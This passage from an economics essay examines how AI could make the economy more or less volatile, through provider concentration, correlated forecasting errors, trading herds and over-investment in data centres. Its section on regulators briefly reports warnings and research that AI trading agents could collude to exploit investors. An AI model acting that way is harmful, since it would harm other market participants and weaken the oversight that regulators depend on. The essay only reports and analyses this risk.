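Employment was 15.5% more volatile in the occupations with a positive score when measured by unpredictable changes from year to year, and 22.5% more volatile when measured by deviations from a long-run trend. In a survey that covers about 300 of these occupations, workers in the exposed ones changed jobs almost 5% more often. Unemployed people were 15.4% more likely to find work in exposed occupations in a given month, and people outside the labour force were 7.1% more likely. Workers who left exposed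 jobs were a third less likely to leave the labour force.

Jobs in these occupations appear and disappear more often, but workers who lose one can replace it more easily. Muñoz Henao and Sly argue that more mobile workers could raise ψ, which would enlarge the effect of every shock on GDP. An increase in ψ from 2 to 2.2 would raise the multiplier by 6.7%, more than twice the effect of the growth in AI production. A fall in the labour share from two thirds to 65% would raise it by another 2.6%, but only if firms can rent as much capital as they want at a fixed price, as the model assumes. That assumption is doubtful when chips and electricity are scarce.

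The labour findings are weaker evidence about AI than they appear. Most of the data predate the technology, so AI did not cause the volatility. An occupation counts as exposed if its score is above zero, and three quarters of the positive scores are below 0.2 on a scale from zero to one. The averages also describe occupations more than workers, because an occupation with a million people gets only one and a half times the weight of one with ten thousand.

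Exposure to AI doesn't necessarily lead to displacement, either. If AI makes people in volatile occupations more productive and employers hire more of them, total employment could become more volatile. If AI eliminates their jobs, those occupations will make up a smaller share of the workforce, and total employment could be steadier than before once the layoffs are over.

### Reliance on a few AI providers

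The calculations so far assume that shocks to different industries are independent. Carvalho and Gabaix found that this was nearly true in the US, where the average correlation between industries' productivity shocks was only 2.3%. AI could change that if hospitals, banks and law firms all come to depend on the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the underlying models at 80%.

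Even a small rise in the correlation between industries would increase aggregate volatility substantially, though nobody has yet measured such a rise. For N equal industries with the same volatility σ, the variance of their average is (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ², where ρ is now the correlation between them. Only the first term shrinks as N grows. With 77 industries, raising ρ from 2.3% to 3.3% increases the standard deviation by 13%, more than four times the effect of AI production since 2019.

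On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down at once (Walker 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). Anthropic's outage lasted just under three hours (Cornelißen 2026, *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*). The overlap may have been a coincidence; CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that the companies had identified no common cause.

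An outage this short hardly affects GDP. If firms producing a tenth of output could do nothing without AI, a three-hour outage would reduce a quarter's output by about 0.06%, and the firms could make up much of the loss later. An outage lasting a full working week would reduce it by almost 0.8%, more than the standard deviation of quarterly growth since 1984, excluding the pandemic. The providers' sales would be a poor measure of that loss, just as electricity bills are a poor measure of the cost of a national blackout.

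Spreading customers across providers would reduce the number of firms affected by each outage, but not the average time a firm spends without AI. To reduce that time, firms need a backup they can switch to. If two providers are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down at the same time for less than an hour a year, compared with 88 hours for one provider alone. The protection is much weaker if both rent the same data centres, or if the second provider can't handle a sudden rush of the first one's customers. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) notes that the infrastructure behind the models is even more concentrated than the model companies, and that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified both kinds of concentration as a possible source of systemic risk.

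Backups help less with mistakes that different models share. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven models how much they would trade in 64 invented market situations. After removing each model's response to mispricing, they found that the remaining behaviour was correlated across models, so averaging across models, however many, could remove only about half of its variance. More capable models behaved more alike, and models from the same company were not detectably more alike than models from different companies.

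*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Averaging the three models' forecasts therefore reduces the typical error by only 8%, while averaging forecasts from three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces it by 32%. These are older models, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models agree more on wrong answers, so the errors of newer models may not be less correlated.

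Shared errors affect the economy only if many people act on them. Spiro looked for signs that AI errors had spread to human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus and found no clear effect. But the test had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. The forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had less reason than most people to copy the models.

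## Automated forecasting in supply chains and financial markets

The best reason to expect AI to steady the economy is that it could help firms predict their sales. A manufacturer that overestimates next quarter's sales fills its warehouses and then has to cut production until it has sold the excess, which a better forecast could help it avoid. But if most firms and investors come to rely on similar forecasts, they could all be wrong at the same time.

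### Why inventories make output swing

Whatever a firm produces, it either sells or adds to its inventories (its stocks of materials, half-finished goods and finished goods). Output therefore equals sales plus the change in inventories, Y = S + ΔI, and its variance is:

Var(Y) = Var(S) + Var(ΔI) + 2Cov(S, ΔI)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if firms tend to add to their stocks when sales rise and negative if they tend to draw them down. Suppose sales have a variance of 4 and inventory changes have a variance of 1. With a covariance of +0.5, the variance of output is 6. With a covariance of −0.5, it is 4, and the standard deviation of output is 18% lower, although sales vary just as much.

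*On the Causes of the Increased Stability of the U.S. Economy* (Kahn, McConnell and Perez-Quiros, 2002) illustrates the value of a forecast with a firm whose sales rise permanently from 50 to 75 units per period. The firm aims to hold stocks equal to twice its sales.

| Period | Sales | Production without warning | Production with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 75 | 50 | 125 |
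| 2 | 75 | 150 | 75 |
| 3 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Without warning, the firm meets the extra demand from stock, which falls from 100 to 75 just as its target rises to 150. It then has to produce 75 units to sell and 75 more to restock. With warning, it produces the same total over the three periods, but its largest increase in production is 75 units instead of 100. If the warning came one period earlier, the firm could build up stock before sales rose and run it down afterwards, which would make the covariance negative.

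### What computers did for durable goods

US makers of durable goods, such as cars and machinery, seem to have made this kind of improvement after 1984. Kahn and colleagues split the variance of the sector's quarterly output growth into the three parts of the identity:

| Part of the variance | 1959–1983 | 1984–2000 | Share of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 5.68 | 3.91 | 13% |
| Inventory changes | 9.11 | 3.92 | 38% |
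| Twice the covariance | 2.68 | −4.12 | 49% |
| Output | 17.46 | 3.70 | 100% |

Durable goods make up about a fifth of GDP but account for more than two thirds of the decline in GDP volatility. Kahn and colleagues attribute this decline to information technology. Factories began to adopt computer-controlled machine tools and just-in-time delivery in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the durable goods sector's inventories later fell by about 30% relative to its sales.

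Their own model suggests that better information was only part of the cause. They assumed that firms at first knew nothing about a change in demand when they decided how much to produce, and later knew 80% of it in advance and held a fifth less stock. In the model, these changes reduced the standard deviation of goods output from 8.2 to 6.5, but in the data it fell to 4.6. Makers of nondurable goods such as food also fit this explanation poorly. Their output was 1.5 times as volatile as their sales before 1984 and 1.6 times afterwards, although they had invested only half as much in IT per worker as makers of durables.

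Stock and Watson objected that sales became steadier too. In a simple model, better inventory control steadies production but not sales. The timing is also a problem, because firms improved their inventory control over many years, while volatility fell abruptly.

Davis and Kahn (2008), in *Interpreting the Great Moderation*, answer the point about sales with a model of factories that build to order. If such a factory can order its parts later, it knows more about demand and runs short less often, so its deliveries become steadier too. Purchasing managers did report shorter lead times after 1983, although 1970s price controls may have lengthened the earlier ones. Davis and Kahn accept Blanchard and Simon's view that the turbulent 1970s only interrupted a long decline in volatility. That is plausible, but it means inventories don't explain the sudden drop around 1984.

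Davis and Kahn also separated swings lasting less than three years from longer ones. The short swings became much smaller after 1983, while the longer ones, which include most of the business cycle, only returned to roughly their size in 1954–1969. So better inventory control probably removed many brief stops and starts in production but did little to reduce longer slumps.

Households' finances did not become steadier either. Davis and Kahn found that the typical six-month change in a household's spending was, if anything, slightly larger after the 1980s. Another study they cite found that swings in household income grew by a third between the early 1970s and the early 2000s. Yet people had become less likely to lose their jobs. Weekly new claims for unemployment benefit fell from 0.46% of employment in 1970–1983 to 0.30% in 1984–2007. Davis and Kahn suspect that employers had started to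 adjust pay where they would once have laid people off. If AI steadied GDP in the same way, many families' finances might be no steadier.

AI forecasts also have less room to reduce the volatility of output than the first computers did. From 1984 to 2000, the variance of output in the whole goods sector was 1.14 and that of sales was 1.02, so matching output to sales would have reduced the standard deviation of output by only about 5%. Services hold almost no inventories, so they have little inventory volatility to remove. To steady output much further, goods producers would have to make production steadier than sales by building up stock well before busy periods, which requires reliable forecasts several quarters ahead.

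### When forecasts fail together

Gita Gopinath, then second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, argued the opposite in her speech *Crisis Amplifier?* (2024). She said AI could turn an ordinary downturn into a deep crisis because models perform poorly when events differ greatly from their training data. If many manufacturers rely on such models, an unfamiliar downturn could cause a series of forecasting errors and rapid swings in production and inventories.

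For the firm that likes to hold stocks of twice its sales, one bad forecast can make production swing widely even when sales are steady. The firm produces enough to cover expected sales and bring its stocks up to twice that number. If it starts with 100 units in stock, it produces three times its forecast minus 100. Suppose sales stay at 50, but the firm's software wrongly predicts 40. The firm cuts production from 50 to 20. It still sells 50, so its stocks fall to 70. In the next period, with the forecast correct again, it has to produce 80 to rebuild them, and then production returns to 50.

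Real firms adjust more gradually than this. But if thousands of them make the same mistake, the forecast can partly come true, because a car maker that cuts production also cuts its orders for steel and tyres.

Correlated forecasting errors, like correlated shocks to different industries, don't cancel out in national output. With many similar firms, the typical error in their combined forecast is about σ√ρ, where σ is each firm's typical error and ρ is the correlation between firms' errors. If AI halves σ but quadruples ρ, the combined error stays the same.

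Spiro's forecasting tests suggest a difference in correlation of about that size between AI models and people. The correlation between firms that use AI should be lower than in those tests, because each firm can give its model data from its own order book. But it would probably rise in a crisis, when past orders are a poor guide and every model has to rely on the same news.

Gopinath described this as "a significant risk", not a prediction, and models have improved greatly since 2024. People also forecast badly in unusual downturns. AI would make matters worse only if its errors were larger or more alike than those of the planners it replaces, or if firms acted on its forecasts faster and with less doubt.

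### How herding and fire sales work

In financial markets, herding means ignoring your own information and copying other people's trades. This can be sensible. Suppose an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Traders act one after another and can see the earlier trades. They know that most of the others have hints too, but the dealer who sets the price doesn't know this and suspects that most trades are random.

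Suppose there have been four purchases and one sale. By Bayes's rule, each purchase multiplies a trader's odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.3, and each sale divides them by the same amount. With three more purchases than sales, the odds are about 11.5 to 1. The dealer learns much less from each trade and sets the price at 62. If the next trader receives a bad hint, the odds fall to about 5 to 1, which still makes the asset worth 83 on average. The trader should therefore ignore the hint and buy. The trader would also buy after a good hint, so later traders learn nothing new from this purchase. If the early buyers were wrong, the price can stay wrong for some time.

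A fire sale can happen even if funds don't copy one another. When prices fall, a fund may have to sell quickly because it has reached a limit on its losses or its clients want their money back. Its sales push prices down further, which brings other funds to their limits. The process is more severe when funds have invested borrowed money.

When funds use similar software, prices can fall less after a small shock but much more after a large one. Suppose ten funds own an asset, and each fund that sells lowers the price by a further 1% of its starting value. If the funds sell after different losses (3%, 6%, 9% and so on up to 30%), an initial fall of 5% makes two of them sell, for a total fall of 7%, and an initial fall of 10% makes four sell, for a total of 14%. If all ten use similar software and sell after a 10% loss, none sells after the 5% fall and the price drops no further, but all ten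 sell after the 10% fall, for a total of 20%.

Gopinath described a version of this spiral in which AI systems given unfamiliar data all move into safe assets at once. The prices of other assets then fall, which seems to confirm that selling was right.

Similar software could also lead lenders to make the same decisions. If five banks each wrongly reject a sound borrower 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.03%. If they use the same scoring model and so make the same mistakes, the chance is 20%. Each bank is as accurate as before, but a borrower rejected by one can no longer expect a different decision from another.

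### Do AI traders herd?

Experiments suggest that AI models copy other traders less than people do, at least when nobody tells them to. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment with the market described above, replacing the original 32 financial professionals with four language models. The models never followed the crowd, and they followed their own hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals.

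The models avoided herding partly because they made a mistake. In the situation above, with a price of 62, one model valued the asset at 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one, ignoring what the earlier trades revealed. In an updated version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) explained to the models how to make the most profitable decision. The models then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. A trading firm would presumably give its models the same guidance, so it is unlikely to use the version that never herds.

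Small changes in wording also affected the models' decisions. When the good hint was green and the bad one red, the models followed their hints 99% of the time. When the colours were reversed, they followed them only 51% of the time, and in a quarter of decisions they planned to buy on bad news and sell on good news.

Discussing *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* at a Dallas Fed conference, Haoyang Liu raised the more basic problem that almost all the information available to an AI model is public. In the experiment, traders with different private hints tend to make different trades. In a real market, a thousand models may read the same central bank statement, interpret it the same way and all sell. This isn't herding by Hansen and Lee's definition, because none of the models has copied another, but the effect on prices is similar. Hansen and Lee deliberately left the risk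 from shared models out of their study.

Models can be very conformist when they have no private information. PsyPost's *artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes an experiment that gave 50 AI agents one of two meaningless opinions each and repeatedly showed them the others' opinions. With GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, all the agents eventually held the same opinion.

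Experiments on whether AI traders produce price bubbles have had mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), the models mostly kept prices near the asset's true value, and their bubbles were weaker than those people usually produce. Less reassuringly, their portfolios were more alike than people's. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found that AI traders predicted recent price changes would continue and reproduced several classic patterns from experiments with people. Changing the prompt made bubbles considerably larger or smaller, so how firms set up their trading systems may matter as much as which model they use.

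All of these are artificial markets, and most of the models are old. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a November 2026 survey, reports that measures of herding exist, but none of the studies it reviewed had applied them to AI agents trading in live markets.

### What regulators have found

Some financial regulators have become more worried about AI trading. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability,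 said in a speech that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*).

AI traders can also destabilize prices by colluding, even if they understand the market perfectly. Research by Dou and Goldstein, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), suggests that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy assets that have been rising in price.

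Nearly nine in ten significant banks in the euro area already use generative AI. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said that most uses still involve limited autonomy, but that agents were beginning to take on more discretion, including in trading strategies (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026). ECB research from November found that banks and asset managers can share risks even when they use AI for different tasks (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026).

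These are mostly warnings, and none identifies a market crash that AI agents caused. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank has been running simulations of AI herding. Simulations can show which conditions are dangerous, but they depend on assumptions about how firms will instruct their agents. The concern is still reasonable, because banks are giving agents more discretion before anyone has seen how they behave together in a crisis.

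### When automation smooths small shocks and worsens large ones

Automation is most likely to have this double effect if reliable forecasts persuade firms to keep smaller reserves. The firm with 100 units in stock could meet a surprise rise in sales from 50 to 75. If years of good forecasts had led it to save money by holding only 15 units, it would run out after selling 65, and any factory waiting for the other 10 might have to stop work.

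Volatility also depends on how similar firms' systems are and how fast they act. In an ordinary quarter, models that predict a change let firms adjust early and gradually. They could do the same at the start of a recession if they detected it in time. But if the models make the same error and firms' systems act on it within minutes, people have little chance to notice the error or step in as buyers. Gopinath recommended that firms test their models against unprecedented events, keep enough human oversight and disclose what would halt automated selling. Holding larger inventories and using different models would also help, though both cost money in normal years.

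Even a large increase in this kind of risk would be hard to detect in the data. Suppose growth usually differs from its average by about 0.5 percentage points, but one quarter in 80 is a disaster in which it is 4 points below average. Automation reduces the usual difference to 0.4 points but deepens the disaster to 6 points below. The standard deviation of growth rises from about 0.67 to 0.78 points, even though 79 quarters out of 80 are calmer. A transition lasting five years would have a 78% chance of containing no disaster. Growth would then look steadier, and firms would have good reason to cut their inventories further and leave more decisions to the software.

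## Expectations of higher productivity and over-investment

The most important forecasts for the AI boom are about AI itself, since a company that orders a data centre today is guessing how useful the technology will be several years from now. Investment can swing widely if many companies guess wrong in the same direction, either building too much and then stopping because they expected too much, or having to catch up later because they expected too little.

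### What a jump in productivity does to hours worked

In the standard business-cycle model, output is Y = A·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3), where K is capital, L is hours worked and A is total factor productivity. If A rises by 1%, the same workers and machines produce 1% more. An hour of work is also worth 1% more, so wages rise and people work more while pay is high. The return on machines also rises, so firms buy more of them, which adds to output in later years.

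Hours worked can fall instead if prices adjust slowly. Suppose a furniture factory needs 100 workers to fill its orders, and new software makes each one 10% more productive. Cutting prices might bring in enough extra orders to keep everyone busy, but if the factory keeps its prices the same and orders don't change, it needs only 91 workers. When most firms keep their prices the same, total hours fall until prices come down or the central bank cuts interest rates enough to raise spending.

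Galí (1999), in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, found that hours worked fell after technology improved in the postwar US. The same happened in the other G7 countries except Japan. He separated technology shocks from all others by assuming that only technology can change labour productivity permanently.

Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson (2003), in *What Happens After a Technology Shock?*, kept Galí's assumption but used the level of hours worked per person instead of its growth rate. They found that hours rise after a technology shock. Hours per person drift slowly over decades, and economists disagree about how to treat that drift, so this method alone can't settle whether hours rise or fall.

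*Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (Basu, Fernald and Kimball, 2006) does not rely on Galí's assumption. Measured productivity rises in booms partly because people work harder and firms run their machines for longer, even without better technology. The paper removes this effect industry by industry. It finds that when technology improved, hours and business investment fell sharply at first, while output hardly changed and rose strongly only after a lag. This is probably the best evidence that hours can fall when technology improves, though it depends on how well the paper measures effort.

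AI could both raise and reduce hours worked, because it also makes some capital goods cheaper. *The Dynamic Effects of Neutral and Investment-Specific Technology Shocks* (Fisher, 2006) found that hours rise when technology makes equipment cheaper. Cheaper computing could therefore create work for builders and electricians while better software reduces hours in offices. The US combination of fast growth and weak hiring in late 2026 is what we would expect if prices are sticky, but a shrinking labour force could also explain the weak hiring.

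### Spending before the gains arrive

A news shock is information about future productivity that changes spending before productivity changes. If investors learn in 2026 that AI will make firms much more productive in 2030, they bid up share prices immediately, and firms start building capacity so that it is ready in time.

Beaudry and Portier (2006), in *Stock Prices, News, and Economic Fluctuations*, looked for news about future productivity in US share prices. They isolated the movements in share prices that were unrelated to current productivity and, separately, the shocks that explain productivity in the long run. The two series were almost identical, which suggests that investors anticipate productivity gains. Consumption, investment and hours worked rose soon after the news, while productivity took years to rise.

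Barsky and Sims (2011), in *News Shocks and Business Cycles*, identified the news differently and found that consumption rose but hours, investment and output fell at first. The simplest theory also predicts this. People who expect to be richer want to spend more and work less straight away, before the economy can produce more, which leaves less for investment. Good news therefore produces an investment boom only if firms have a reason to invest before productivity rises.

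AI firms have a reason to invest before productivity rises, because data centres and power connections take a long time to build. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach about $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure equals 2.4% of US GDP, although some of the spending is abroad. Yet in *AI and the global economy* (July 2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, still described the productivity payoff as uncertain and uneven.

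### Building for 3% growth and getting 1.5%

In a hypothetical economy, output is 100 and business capital is worth 100. A tenth of the capital wears out each year, the workforce is constant, and firms want their capital to grow in line with output. They expect output per hour to grow by 3% a year and invest accordingly for five years, which raises their capital to 115.9.

The table shows what happens if firms then discover the actual growth rate, expect it to continue, and gradually correct their mistake over another five years.

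| Actual productivity growth | Capital in place after five years | Capital firms want | Investment in year 5 | Investment in year 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 115.9 | 107.7 | 14.6 | 11.6 | −21% |
| 3% | 115.9 | 115.9 | 14.6 | 15.1 | +3% |
| 4.5% | 115.9 | 124.6 | 14.6 | 18.6 | +27% |

At 1.5% growth, firms have built in five years what they needed in ten, so they stop expanding and only replace what wears out. The drop in investment equals 2.8% of output. Unless others spend more, output falls even though productivity has risen every year and is still rising, so a bust does not prove that the technology was useless.

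If productivity grows by 4.5%, the firms have too little capital and a second boom follows. The boom raises average growth but also adds to volatility.

The example exaggerates the problem by assuming that nobody notices for five years. After two years, firms would have had only 3% too much capital, compared with 7.6% after five. But the example also leaves out the layoffs and credit losses that could make the slump worse.

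Productivity gains that arrive late can do as much damage as gains that are too small, because computer hardware ages quickly. *AI Capex Arms Race*, a blog post, notes that the hyperscalers had extended the assumed life of their servers from four years to five or six. A server that goes three years without paying customers has used up at least half of that assumed life.

### Why investment can fall even if AI succeeds

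Firms can forecast a technology perfectly and still cut investment sharply once they have built what they need. Suppose they own AI capital worth 100, a fifth of which wears out each year, so they invest 20 a year to maintain it. A sudden jump in productivity then makes them want capital worth 270. If they add the extra 170 evenly over three years while replacing what wears out, investment climbs to 99 in the third year. The next year, they only need to replace what wears out, so investment falls by 46% to 54.

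The figure of 270 comes from Wachter and Wachter, who estimated that the AI sector would have to become about 2.7 times more productive to justify the investment projected for 2027, about $1.09 trillion. In their model, the capital that firms want rises in proportion to productivity. When productivity jumps, firms still have only their old capital, which is suddenly far less than they want, so investment surges.

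They also allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance each year for two years. Firms have to build before they know whether the next jump will come. If capital earns a third of the sector's income, the amount they want is proportional to:

z · [(1−p) + p·2.7^(2/3)]^(3/2)

Here z is current productivity and p is the probability of a jump next year. When p rises from zero to 50%, firms want 78% more capital, even though productivity has not changed. If the jump then happens and firms expect no further jumps, they want 2.7 times the original amount, so they keep investing. If it doesn't happen and they stop expecting one, they have 78% more capital than they need.

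The investors in this example judged the odds correctly and made a reasonable bet. Rules against speculation or misleading claims would not have prevented the bust, because nobody was speculating wildly or lying.

Wachter and Wachter get the factor of 2.7 by assuming that firms invest until the last dollar just breaks even, so it isn't independent evidence that AI will be that productive. If firms have other reasons to spend, they may expect much less from the technology than their budgets imply.

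### The race for a few dominant positions

One reason firms may over-invest is fear of losing the market to a rival. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models the AI boom as a contest in which a few winners take most of the revenue. A firm that invests more improves its own chances partly by reducing its rivals' chances, and it has no reason to take their loss into account.

A textbook contest, simpler than the BIS model, shows how this leads to over-investment. Five firms compete for one position worth $1,000 billion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If a firm spends x billion dollars and all five together spend X billion, its expected profit is 1,000·x/X − x billion dollars.

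Suppose five firms compete for a $1 trillion prize, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If each spends $80 billion, each has a 20% chance. If one firm doubles its spending to $160 billion, its chance rises to 33%, which adds $133 billion to its expected winnings for an extra $80 billion. The other firms have the same incentive. Once all five spend $160 billion, each is back to a 20% chance and is $80 billion worse off. They stop there because one more dollar of spending would add exactly one dollar of expected winnings. With n firms, total spending is (n−1)/n of the prize, or 80% in this case.

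A larger investment boom leaves the industry less able to survive a disappointment. Suppose the prize turns out to be worth only $500 billion. Having spent $800 billion in total, the five firms lose $300 billion, whereas they would have made $100 billion if they had spent only $400 billion.

*The AI investment race* adds debt, shareholdings between the firms and specialised hardware that is hard to sell in a bust, which all deepen the losses. In its model, rushing to invest early for a head start also makes a bust more likely. When the model uses figures from company accounts and disclosed deals, investment is about 1.5 times the socially efficient level, or around three times if demand is less elastic. If those ratios applied to the roughly $1.14 trillion of capital expenditure in 2025 and 2026, the efficient amount would have been about $760 billion or $380 billion respectively.

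The elasticity of demand measures how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose the industry increases its computing capacity by 50%. With an elasticity of 2, it can sell all the capacity by cutting prices 18%, and revenue rises 22%. With an elasticity of 0.5, prices have to fall 56%, and revenue falls by a third. In the second case, the additional data centres are worth little to the industry, but each firm may still want more of them so it can take customers from its rivals.

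BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) uses a contest model in which the industry's combined revenue, after investment and debt costs, shrinks as capital expenditure rises. This net revenue can become negative if AI is only half as productive as firms expected and investors withdraw some of their funding.

The efficient level of investment is harder to estimate than these ratios suggest, because AI firms receive only part of the value their technology creates for others. A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) argued that the US stock market boom is useful because, without it, private investors would spend too little on AI for this reason. If the benefits to others are large enough, AI investment may not be excessive for society as a whole.

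Those benefits would not prevent a bust, though. Firms have to repay their lenders out of revenue, and they earn nothing from people who benefit without paying. Many of the companies that funded a boom could therefore go bankrupt even if it made the country richer.

### Is there enough demand?

Evidence from 2026 suggests a shortage of computing capacity. BIS reported growing bottlenecks in electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. Wachter and Wachter list large advance commitments, including 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips for Anthropic and 2 gigawatts for OpenAI, with deliveries beginning to increase in 2027. The value of leases that Microsoft had signed but not yet started more than doubled, from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

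Shortages can encourage over-investment. The BIS warns that firms worried about missing out sign long contracts for future capacity, which they must honour even if demand is lower than expected. Similarly, car makers and shops may order more than they need when a supplier is running short.

The contracts are also weaker evidence of demand than they look. Some involve what BIS calls circular financing, where a chip maker or hyperscaler buys a stake in an AI company that agrees to buy its chips or computing power. The agreement is based on what the AI company expects to sell, but its own customers have not promised to buy anything. A rising share of the investment also relies on long-term debt, according to Eren (2026) in *Building AI on credit*, so a modest shortfall in revenue could be serious. *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that if he bought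 enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue and earned $800 billion, nothing could save him from bankruptcy.

The assumption that a few firms will dominate looks reasonable, since three companies already have about 80% of the market for the underlying models. But it is unclear how secure their positions are. If customers can switch easily, dominating the market is worth less than firms think. They could still over-invest, because they would discover this only after spending the money.

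Demand is the weaker part of the calculation. Today's shortages show that customers want more computing power at current prices, but not how much prices would have to fall if capacity doubled. The estimate of over-investment can double depending on the size of that fall, so it is safer to treat 1.5 as a plausible figure than as a measurement.

Strong demand might not bring steady investment either. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models how a technology spreads through a growing market. Investment settles down under some settings, but under others demand recovers quickly after each bust, firms rush to meet it again, and the booms and busts generally get larger. If AI followed the second pattern, a first bust could be followed by worse ones.

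### Uncertainty about AI

While some firms race to invest in AI, others may put off hiring or investment until they know what it can do. Suppose a firm can train an employee for $50,000. The training is equally likely to bring in $120,000, if AI doesn't take over the job, or nothing, if it does. Training now has an expected profit of $10,000. Suppose waiting a year would reveal whether AI will take over the job, but reduce the income from training to $110,000. The firm would then train the employee only if AI won't take over the job, making $60,000 half the time, or $30,000 on average, so waiting is better even though training now would be profitable.

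*The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (Reyes, 2026) measures uncertainty about AI by the share of articles in 20 news outlets that mention AI, the economy and uncertainty together. The index jumped after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, a US executive order on AI that October and the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. It was only weakly correlated with other measures of economic uncertainty (between −0.2 and 0.2). During the pandemic, for example, the other measures rose sharply while the AI index barely moved.

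Reyes then estimated how US share prices, wages, hours, employment and industrial production respond when the index rises unexpectedly. AI news often combines good and bad prospects, so he tried to separate uncertainty from optimism about productivity. Share prices fell sharply and stayed lower. Hours fell temporarily, and wages fell for longer. Employment and industrial production fell less and recovered sooner. Reyes suggests that employers cut hours but kept their staff because replacing them would be expensive. He also suggests that workers who were unsure of finding another job were less able to bargain for a raise.

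These results are some evidence that AI can weaken the economy before it automates many jobs, but they should be treated cautiously. The data run from January 2016 to April 2025, and almost three quarters of those months came before ChatGPT. Much of the movement in the index comes from the just over two years that followed. In that period the Federal Reserve also raised interest rates until July 2023 and cut them from September 2024. Reyes left inflation and interest rates out of his main model, which makes it harder to tell their effects from those of AI. Even if his estimates are right, the effect on output is small and brief, so uncertainty about AI is more likely to add to swings in share prices and pay than to cause a recession.

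### Forecasters have underestimated AI progress

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before, which is a reason not to treat every AI boom as over-investment. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict how well AI would do on four tests a year later. As he reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), the forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the actual score was 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on a test of general knowledge. AI improved less than they expected only on a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images.

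In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Someone who had judged AI investment excessive on the basis of such forecasts would have greatly underestimated the technology.

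Economic forecasts vary even more widely. Reyes cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise US GDP by only 0.9% to 1.6% over a decade, while Wachter and Wachter's scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to growth by 2030. No single level of investment would suit both ends of that range. If AI progress keeps exceeding expectations, firms will keep raising their investment plans, and the boom could last much longer than sceptics expect. But once investors get used to good surprises, they may start to invest on the assumption that more will follow, and progress that only matches the old forecasts would then disappoint them.

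Better AI also doesn't guarantee better returns on data centres. When DeepSeek released its cheaper model in January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell sharply because investors thought AI companies might need fewer chips. Cheaper models can increase use enough to fill the data centres anyway, but only if demand is elastic. Otherwise, AI could be far more useful than forecasters predicted while some of the data centres built for it are worth less than they cost.

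## Debt, falling asset prices and the size of a possible bust

If data centres turn out to be worth less than they cost, the damage to the rest of the economy will depend largely on how their owners paid for them. A company that used its own profits can write off the loss and continue operating, but one that borrowed may have to sell assets, cut other investment, or default and pass part of the loss to its lenders. In 2025 the largest AI companies still relied mostly on profits, but in 2026 they and their suppliers have borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars.

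### How borrowing enlarges a loss

A company with assets of 100 and debts of 60 has equity of 40, so its leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, is 2.5. If its assets lose 5% of their value, it has 95 but still owes 60. Its equity falls to 35, a loss of 12.5%, and its leverage rises to 2.7. To bring leverage back to 2.5, it has to sell 7.5 of assets and use the money to repay debt, which leaves it with assets of 87.5.

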